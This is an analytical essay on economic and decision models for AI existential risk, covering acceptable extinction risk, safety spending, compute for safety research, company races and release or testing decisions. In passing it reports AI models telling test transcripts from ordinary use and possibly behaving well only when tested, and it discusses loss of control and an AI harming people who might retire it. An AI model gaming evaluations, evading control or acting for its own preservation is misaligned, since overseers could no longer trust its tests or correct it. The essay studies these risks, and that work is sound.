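Here δ is the yearly risk, so e^(−δT) is the chance of surviving T years. N is the number of people, and dividing by ρ, the discount rate on welfare, adds up welfare over all future years. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at the rate g, and u converts it into utility. N and 1/ρ only scale the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T. A planner who cares greatly about future generations would therefore stop the AI at the same point as one who cares much less.

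The choice depends on how much people value their lives relative to their consumption. If the life of a typical American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times yearly consumption per person. Running the AI for one year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, which is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner should switch the AI on. If the danger were 2 percent a year, the expected loss would be 12 percent of consumption, and the planner should never switch it on.

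As people grow richer, an extra dollar benefits them less, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth g ÷ δ years of consumption, or ten in this example.

How soon that happens depends on η, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones takes the utility function that Weitzman used for climate change and adds a constant, ū, so that being alive is better than being dead:

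u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η)

When η is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the last term. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best choices are as follows.

| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With η at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With η at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. People already have six-sevenths of the highest possible utility, so they have little to gain from risking it.

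Jones calls the yearly dangers of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", but changing them has a limited effect on the accepted risk when η is 2 or more. Other values of growth and danger give different stopping times, but with η at 2 the planner never accepts a total chance of extinction above about 5.4 percent. For instance, tripling growth to 30 percent a year raises the accepted risk only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. The maximum falls to about 2.9 percent with η at 3 and rises to 63 percent with η at 1.

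The value of η therefore matters far more than how fast AI makes the economy grow, and it matters most in the range where official values lie. The White House adopted a value of 1.4 for distributional weights in 2023. At that value, the planner would run the AI for nearly ten years and accept a 9 percent chance of extinction. The British Treasury uses 1.0 for discounting, which gives the 33 percent chance in the table.

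The risk people would accept also depends on their wealth. With η at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption. That person would want the AI switched on even at a risk of 2 percent a year, which the average American would refuse. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, so a planner acting for everyone might accept more risk than these results suggest.

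The comparison also assumes that the economy stops growing once the AI is off. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Houlden assumed that the economy would keep growing by 2 percent a year. With η very close to 1, this shortened the best run from 37 years to 15, because people no longer had to choose between a dangerous AI and permanent stagnation.

### What if AI also lengthens lives?

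Jones then considers a single decision to adopt the AI or never use it. Adopting it brings a one-time chance of extinction. The planner adds up everyone's utility over all future time, with and without the AI, and adopts it if the risk is below this cut-off:

Cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

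| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the two lower rows, infinite wealth hardly changes the cut-off, but longer lives raise it to more than a quarter, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do. The planner in this example discounts the future by 2 percent a year, and half of that discount comes from the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5 percent and makes the future worth a third more. The planner would accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything for that gain alone.

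Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with η at 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off falls from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 percent. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50 percent chance of extinction.

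These high figures depend on the choice being between AI now and no AI ever. If a safer AI could bring the same cures a year later, an extra half a percent of the population would die during the delay. Counting deaths alone, the planner should wait if a year of safety research would cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones agrees that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further, and regards the cut-offs as a guide to the decision at that point.

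Houlden modeled a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI growth of 30 percent. In most cases the pause reduced welfare because it delayed the growth. It helped only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. These results do not cover a pause that makes a large difference to safety. Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, and in August 2025 corrected a programming error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was worthwhile.

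### How much is safety worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build the AI and asks how much the United States should spend on making it safer. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this amount is about 6 percent of GDP a year.

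The country should pay that much only if the money removes the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones writes the risk as:

Risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction with no spending, φ is the share of that chance that money can remove, x is the amount spent and α is how well the spending works. In the main case, the chance of extinction within ten years is 1 percent, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The country should increase spending until the risk reduction from one more dollar is worth only a dollar.

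| Assumptions | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future generations count for twice as much as people now alive | 29.5% |

At least in the March 2025 version, these results are inconsistent with the values they are based on. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, but removing the entire risk was worth only $100,000 a person. The cause appears to be an error in the units. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption but enters this as 180 ten-year periods, the unit he uses for income, which makes the value of each life ten times too high.

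With consistent units, each result in the table applies to a risk ten times as large as the one stated. In the main case, the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent if the chance is 5 percent. If the chance is below about 2.4 percent, the country should spend nothing unless it gives weight to future generations. With the weight in the table's last row, a 1 percent chance would justify spending about 2.7 percent of GDP.

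Heavy spending is therefore still justified for anyone who accepts a risk of 5 or 10 percent, the median answers AI researchers gave in the survey Leigh cited. Purely selfish grounds don't justify it at a risk of 1 percent, which Jones treats as high enough. In January 2026 he still told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

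Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, such as a chance of extinction between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. The mismatch in units makes this average too high for the risks he entered. The simulations also assume that governments know in advance how well their spending will work. Real governments don't, so they have good reason to start with a smaller programme and learn from the results.

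The most doubtful input is whether spending would reduce the risk. A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) asked how much risk each dollar removes, and feared that suddenly spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. The commenter noted that people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones estimates how well spending reduces risk, but his formula doesn't allow for spending that increases it.

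The value of a life can also be disputed. According to the economist Joshua Gans, Judith Chevalier inferred a value of only about $750,000 from what society spends on asteroid defense. With that figure and consistent units, the country should spend nothing in the main case unless the chance of extinction is above about 30 percent. But $750,000 over 40 years is less than $19,000 a year, under half of what an average American consumes, and people are unlikely to value a year of life at less than they spend in it. The low spending on asteroid defense more likely reflects how little credit politicians get for preventing disasters.

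In an October 2025 report, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, asked what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI risks to justify the costs, rather than choosing a single estimate. The same break-even method can be applied to the 1 percent of GDP that Jones recommends spending, which is about $860 a person each year. At $10 million per life, that is worth spending if each year's spending lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 11,600.

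*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also weighs AI's benefits against the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "p(doom)". Jones says the paper thoroughly reviews earlier work, much of it from outside economics, and offers a rich framework for thinking about the trade-off.

*The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that the yearly danger stays constant, but Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed in 2020 that it rises with total consumption and falls as people do more to reduce it. If the danger rises as the economy grows, the planner should switch off the dangerous AI sooner.

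### Dividing up the computing power

An AI company can also give up computing power to improve safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one company during the 18 months between an AI that can do a programmer's work and an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The company normally uses 50 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. In the model, this split leads to a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

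In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger, halving it about every eight months at the normal rate. A regulator can require more safety research, but customers may not lose more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months. If the regulator diverts computers from customers at a steady rate, this limit allows the share used for safety research to rise from 5 to about 15 percent. Tripling the share speeds up learning by only 36 percent, because Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated computers and that adding computers brings diminishing returns for the rest.

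The regulator does better by moving more of the computers early, since early knowledge protects against everything that follows. The best plan of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the same method lowers it to 14 percent. Slowing down capabilities work as well improved the result by less than one percentage point in the plans Gan tested.

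Taking some computing power from capability research is sometimes better than taking it all from customers. Slowing that research delays the finished AI, and so delays the moment when the research computers become free to serve customers. If customers could use all those computers, the loss from the delay is large and customers should give up some service now. If they could use less than about 64 percent of the company's total computing power, capability research should contribute too. Gan adds that at least 73 percent of one leading company's spending on computing in 2026 was for purposes other than paying customers. If the research share is that high, slowing research causes a smaller loss than cutting service, even when customers could use everything.

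The estimated fall in risk depends on a guess about how productive safety research is. Gan set this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, an assumption based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project. The regulator must also distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult in practice.

The regulator in this model has to let the company finish, but Jones's cut-offs suggest that stopping should be an option. A 51 percent risk is above every cut-off in the table for η of 2 or 3. A 14 percent risk would be acceptable at those values only if AI also halved the death rate. The comparison is rough because losing control of AI may not kill everyone, but even the best way of dividing up the computers could leave a risk that Jones's planner would refuse.

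### When companies race

A planner who controls the only dangerous AI can switch it off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models several companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

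They also find that when there are more than a certain number of companies, all of them race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As an invented example, suppose AGI would bring the winner $100 billion if it went well, but a catastrophe would cost every company $300 billion, including those that didn't race. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, a company with no rivals should not build AGI, because it would expect to lose $20 billion (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300).

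If rivals will build the technology anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose $90 billion. If it joins with a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to lose $76 billion, because it might collect the prize. It would still join even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 34 percent. Wioletta Dziuda gave UChicago Harris (2026) the paper's explanation for such behaviour: "Because other firms are racing."

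In the model, more money or computing power always speeds up development, but its effect on danger depends on the number of companies. Extra resources make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster, but more dangerous when there are many. A tax on computer chips, which Jones has suggested as a way to pay for safety research, might therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding promises to go slowly and a cautious public project can each help in some conditions. A credible promise from one company gives its rivals less reason to hurry.

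Competition can also make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition* by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), a company may release an AI too early because it wants the advantage of being first, or wait too long because it wants to learn from a rival's mistakes. Premature release is more likely when companies use similar technology. Whether competition increases danger therefore depends on how much a company gains by being first, which nobody has measured for AGI.

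### What do critics say?

Writing about Jones's spending paper, Joshua Gans argued that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down drastically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that slowing down is the only known method, safety requires giving up growth and delaying cures, and Jones's smooth curve of risk against spending does not apply. Gan's model offers another way to reduce the risk, but only if safety research can use the extra computers.

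AI companies' failure to slow down is only weak evidence that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Companies in a race may keep going even when all of them would be better off stopping, as in the invented example above.

Gans also doubts the common argument that a superintelligent AI would drive people extinct because they threaten its existence. He argues that people would not threaten something so valuable to them, so the AI would have no reason to attack. But companies retire valuable models whenever they have better ones, so a particular AI could face a threat even if people wanted to keep AI in general. An AI might also harm people without fearing them. Jones's estimate of the risk includes people who use AI to make a deadly virus, and Gans himself thinks misuse by malicious people deserves more attention.

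Jones acknowledges that his model counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and the right cut-offs for them would be lower than those in his table.

Another omission has the opposite effect, making it look safer to stop than it is. In Jones's model, humanity is safe for ever once the planner switches off the AI. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner have shown that faster progress can lower the total risk if standing still is dangerous too. Suppose other threats, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and a safe AI could eliminate them. Waiting ten years for that AI would then add about a 1 percent chance of extinction, which the planner would have to weigh against the risk that waiting removes.

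Most of these models also focus on a single, irrecoverable catastrophe. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) instead considers repeated accidents, misuse and disruption, and compares four scenarios with different costs. A country that develops the best AI first could still gain less than a slower rival that handles such accidents better. If so, some safety measures would pay for themselves even if the chance of extinction were zero.

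## What would a decision model for training or releasing an AI model need?

Models of the whole economy address how much danger a planner should accept from AI in general. A company that has finished training an AI model has a narrower decision to make, such as whether to release it this week or test it for three more months, and could use an ordinary decision analysis. The analyst would have to state who is deciding, on whose behalf, and what the options are. For each option, the analyst would have to state when it could happen, whether anyone could undo it, how it might cause harm, and what benefits it would bring. The analysis would also need a way to value the results and a rule for picking the best option. No large developer appears to have published a complete analysis of this kind.

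### Who decides, and what are the options?

A decision model has to specify whose gains and losses count. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives one formula for a company and another for a planner acting for society. The company maximises its profit minus the share of the harm that falls on it, while the planner counts all the benefits and all the harm. At present, the company's own executives usually decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against entrusting such choices to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, his company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

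The options differ most in what the company can take back.

| Option | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|
| Delay training | Everything, since it can start later |
| Train the AI model and use it only internally | It can stop using the model, but cannot recall a stolen copy |
| Test for longer, or withhold | It can release later, but users lose the benefits in the meantime |
| Release to vetted users | It can withdraw access |
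| Release widely on its own servers | It can restrict or withdraw the model, but cannot reverse harm already done |
| Publish the weights | Almost nothing |

An AI model's weights (unrelated to distributional weights) are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them once they are out. Publishing is therefore like building on the wetland, because the company gives up the chance to act on what it learns later. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with the model. But published weights let a hospital run the model without sending patient data elsewhere, and let outside researchers check the developer's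 claims.

### Routes to harm

An AI model could do serious harm if people misuse it, thieves copy it, or it acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Each option affects these risks differently. For example, withholding an AI model keeps it from ordinary criminals but doesn't stop a spy from copying the weights from the company's servers.

Commey's main point is that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A state agency may steal the weights, train a copy on the AI model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign rival's model. Volunteers who maintain free software usually can't. Commey writes the capability that immediate release adds to a group after t years, compared with restriction, as:

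Extra capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the AI model is to the group, λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and e^(−λt) is the chance that it still has none after time t. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, the chance of still having none is 39 percent for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. If the AI model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders. But release also gives nearly the model's full usefulness to small-time criminals who had no substitute, so it could still be a mistake.

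Another uncertain input is whether a rival will release a similar AI model during a delay. If one does, the delay prevents less harm and users lose less by waiting.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a company could release an AI model today. Release would bring the world $5 billion in benefits during the first 90 days and $20 billion later. With probability p, the model is dangerous, and releasing it then causes an expected loss of $1,000 billion. That could be a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. In billions of dollars:

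Release now = 25 − 1,000p

The company could instead test for 90 days. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous AI models but also stops 10 percent of safe ones, and the company never releases a model that fails. A safe model passes nine times out of ten and then brings $20 billion, because users have lost the first 90 days. A dangerous one slips through one time in five, bringing $20 billion in benefits and $1,000 billion in harm:

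Test first = (1 − p) × 0.9 × 20 + p × 0.2 × (20 − 1,000) = 18 − 214p

Withholding the AI model is worth zero.

| Chance that the AI model is dangerous | Release now | Test first | Withhold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.0 | 17.8 | 0 | Release now |
| 0.5% | 20.0 | 16.9 | 0 | Release now |
| 1% | 15.0 | 15.9 | 0 | Test first |
| 5% | −25.0 | 7.3 | 0 | Test first |
| 10% | −75.0 | −3.4 | 0 | Withhold |

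At 1 percent, testing is better, 15.86 to 15. Releasing now is better below about 0.9 percent, and withholding is better above about 8.4 percent.

Nobody can tell a 0.8 percent chance from a 1 percent chance, but the difference hardly matters in this example because the two best options are worth almost the same near the break-even value. Large errors matter much more, especially underestimates. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, a company that tests first loses about $3 billion by waiting. If it is 5 percent, a company that releases at once does about $32 billion worse than if it had tested.

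Using the most likely value of p can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance that p is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The weighted average is 1.09 percent, which is above the break-even value, so the company should test first even though the expert thinks p is probably well below that value.

The result depends just as much on what share of dangerous AI models the test catches. If it caught only half, the break-even value would rise to 1.4 percent. If it caught fewer than about 28 percent, testing would never be the best option. The company should then release at once if p is below 2.5 percent and withhold if p is higher.

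The answer may be quite different for the company's shareholders. Suppose they receive a fifth of the benefits and bear 1 percent of the harm. Releasing now is then worth 5 − 10p to them and testing first is worth 3.6 − 4.8p, so they gain by skipping the test unless p is above 27 percent.

The choice also depends on the decision rule. If p is known only to lie between 0.1 and 10 percent, maximin favours withholding, because the worst result of withholding is zero. Minimax regret favours testing, because testing is never more than about $6 billion worse than the best option.

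### Why training is a separate decision

A company can test a finished AI model before deciding whether to release it, but when deciding whether to train one, it must forecast from earlier models. At that stage it also has different options, such as waiting, training a smaller model or improving its security first. Some of the danger begins before release, because companies often use their most advanced AI models internally first. Ziosi and colleagues say far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

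In a decision tree, training comes before release, so the analyst works backwards from the release decision. Suppose training costs $3 billion, and a dangerous AI model would cause another $500 billion of expected harm through theft or internal use, whether or not the company released it. If p is 1 percent, the best release decision is worth $15.86 billion, and training is worth 15.86 − 3 − 5 = $7.86 billion.

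If p is 3 percent, the company should still test the AI model once it exists, and testing is worth $11.58 billion. But training is worth 11.58 − 3 − 15 = −$6.42 billion, so the company should not have trained the model, which an analyst who considered only the release decision would miss.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next AI model, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It said it would wait longer if the work was not going well enough by January.

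Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. These claims can both be true, since the delay may hurt Anthropic substantially in commercial terms while barely slowing progress. If so, its value to everyone else depends almost entirely on the security work.

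### How good is the evidence?

Capability tests supply the most evidence. They show whether an AI model can, for example, break into a simulated company network. Ziosi and colleagues explain that such results don't measure risk by themselves, because whether a skill leads to harm also depends on the people, tools and defences involved. Testers may also give an AI model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the score. A high score is therefore good evidence that an AI model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

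An AI model may also recognise when it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading AI models a mix of transcripts from tests and ordinary use. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. If a dangerous AI model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the real catch rate could be far below the 80 percent in the example. Researchers can estimate the rate by training AI models to have known faults and seeing how many the test finds, but natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

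Safeguard tests give clearer numbers. In early 2025, Anthropic reported an automated test of 10,000 attempts to extract dangerous answers, in which new filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. At the lower rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer may not be enough to build a weapon. To estimate the risk from this result, the analyst also needs to know how persistent attackers are, how quickly the company would notice them and what they could do with an answer.

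Researchers often ask experts to fill such gaps. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that other researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. Analysts break an attack into steps, estimate how often attackers succeed at each one without AI, and use test scores to judge how much AI would help. If an attack has three steps with success rates of 50, 20 and 10 percent, the whole attack succeeds 1 percent of the time. If AI doubles the success rates of the last two steps, that rises to 4 percent.

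This method shows exactly where experts disagree, but errors multiply. If experts overestimate every step by 50%, the final figure is about 3.4 times too high. Records of real cyberattacks can correct some of these mistakes, but there are no comparable records for loss of control over AI.

Benefit estimates may matter as much as risk estimates. Commey ran simulations that varied 13 inputs to compare policies for releasing an AI model. Keeping the model under controlled access was the best policy in 31.5 percent of cases when the extra benefits of wider release were small, and in 6.5 percent when they were large.

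The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024. A company deciding whether to train or release a new model needs to estimate instead how much value it would add beyond the models people already have. For example, if the model made generative AI 10 percent more valuable, a 90-day delay would cost those users about $2.4 billion.

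Surveys like this leave out benefits that nobody has experienced yet. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If he is right, slowing AI as a whole could lead to many deaths that it would have prevented. But we still wouldn't know how much one AI model would contribute during a 90-day test, especially if medical researchers could use it during that time.

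Forecasts of catastrophe differ the most. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss their disagreements for eight weeks. At the end, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20 percent in the worried group and 0.1 percent among the sceptics.

These forecasts cover all AI until the end of the century, so an analyst has to decide how much of the risk to assign to one release. Suppose 100 AI models share the risk equally, and each dangerous one has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the worked example. The sceptics' forecast then implies that p is 0.1 percent, and the worried group's implies that it is 20 percent. The sceptics would release the AI model at once, and the worried group would withhold it. If an analyst gave the two groups equal weight, p would be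 about 10 percent and the company should withhold the model. This disagreement is large enough to change which option the company should choose, unlike the difference between 0.8 and 1 percent.

### Giving defenders a head start

A company can release an AI model to the public, withhold it, or give it to some people first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a company whose new AI model can help both defenders, who repair software, and attackers. The company decides how many weeks defenders can use the model before it becomes public.

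Defenders then race to patch flaws in software before attackers exploit them. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, and can also find the flaw by waiting for the patch and studying it. Each step has a certain chance of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

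| Step | Chance per week with Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance per week with Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Build an attack | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25 percent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker who finds the flaw independently is ready to attack after about 7 weeks (1 ÷ 0.31 + 1 ÷ 0.26), while the defender needs about 10 weeks to send out a patch. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, building the attack takes nearly 12 weeks, so on average the patch comes first.

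This is why Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between attackers and defenders matters more than how good the AI model is. When both sides switched together from GPT-4o to the much newer Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were hardly better off.

The company in the model chooses the head start that maximises:

Payoff = defenders' welfare − weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay

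For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, the best head start was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. One unit of welfare is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that no user has patched. The head start improved defenders' welfare by 3.48 units, against a loss of 1.2 units from the delay.

Landolt and colleagues then varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four successive upgrades between AI models. Giving defenders a head start was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of cases. But they got these rates by having the AI model GPT-5.1 play five different security experts and turn published test results into weekly chances of success. The simulated experts are likely to share mistakes because they all came from the same model, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than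 the differences between them.

The researchers also had no data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from a range they explored. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was only 12 weeks. They accept that the model cannot give a precise duration. Its support for giving a head start is more convincing than its support for 168 days (24 weeks) in particular.

The model also assumes that attackers cannot get the new AI model, or one like it, during the head start. Commey drops this assumption and calculates the chance that defenders finish in time:

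Chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)W))

Here W is the length of the head start in years, μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. In Commey's main case, defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. A 168-day head start then succeeds about 58 percent of the time, and a 90-day one about 42 percent. If defenders took two years and attackers three months, even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine.

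Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start followed by public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent, a head start in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent, and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of combinations when the input ranges were narrow and 32 percent when they were wide.

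Anthropic has tried giving defenders a head start. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says the company declined to release Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Landolt and colleagues report that Anthropic instead gave selected partners early access. One of them, Mozilla, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Defenders can evidently use a head start well, though we can't tell from the number of repairs how many attacks they prevented.

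### Developers can change the risk

The worked example treats p as a fixed property of the AI model, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. The risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train an AI model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

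A decision model should therefore give p a different value for each option. If safety work during the 90-day test also halved the chance that the AI model was dangerous, testing first would be worth 18 − 107p billion dollars. At an initial chance of 1 percent, the value of testing first would rise from $15.86 billion to $16.93 billion.

Amodei goes further and says the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks reaching a very small risk would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. The analyst would need to know how much each month of safety work reduces the danger, but as Gan noted, nobody has measured this yet.

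To gain time for such work, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable AI model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The proposal restricts research rather than public release, so unlike in the worked example, users would not have to lose the first 90 days of benefits. The main drawback would be slower progress afterwards.

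Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI). The total delay is longer than 60 days because the wait applies to one new AI model after another. It is still only about four months because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

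Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. According to The Straits Times, Amodei wrote that even a limited wait stops a new AI model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's offer wholly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of AI models once they begin improving themselves in earnest, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

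To settle this dispute, a decision analyst needs to know what the company would do with the time, as well as how many days it would have. Twelve weeks might be enough to repair a known security weakness, but not to discover how to control an AI much more capable than people.

### Could assessors inside AI companies check the analysis?

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices from inside the company. METR's assessors have access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier AI company to accept such assessors.

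They could check much more than an outsider who reads only the company's final report. They could rerun capability tests with better tools, look for failed tests that the company left out, and see whether the safeguards work as described. They could also read early drafts to find out whether someone lowered p after the executives chose a release date. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that testers who see only an AI model's answers are likely to miss risks that deeper access would reveal.

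METR has already estimated one input to a decision model that outsiders could hardly have measured. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's AI models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Anyone deciding how long a waiting period should last would want that estimate.

The probability of catastrophe is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government might eventually require each company to keep its existential risk below 1 percent a month, as estimated by independent assessors. The group thinks this is the best kind of regulation in principle but warns that it would need more preparation and might be hard to carry out well. A company's safety record would help the assessors very little, because the chance of a year without catastrophe would be 89 percent if the true risk were 1 percent a month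 and 99 percent if it were 0.1 percent.

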